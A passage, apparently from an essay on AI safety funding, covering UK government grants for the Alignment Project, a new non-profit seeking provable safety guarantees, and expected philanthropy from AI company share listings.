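The British government has been a less steady funder. In February 2026, a second round of the Alignment Project was due to open, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. That round is now unlikely to happen this year, although UK AISI expects to offer other academic grants. First-round grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged roughly £450,000. That average can pay a small team for a few years, so a 15-year programme would need to win several such grants in a row from a funder that has already changed its plans once.

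The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a new non-profit founded by researchers from cryptography and other fields, wants to define safety precisely and then design systems with guarantees that people can analyse before they use the systems. It expects definitions and methods to develop together, as they did in cryptography, and also aims to prove impossibility results. Such work could keep much of its value even if AI interrupted it.

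Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. Only some of that would go to AI safety. If most of the safety money went to quick empirical projects, their returns would diminish and theory would become a better use of the next dollar. But theorists might not be able to use much of it. Resolution says the field is short of experienced researchers who can help found new teams, and admits that its own hiring may make the shortage worse.
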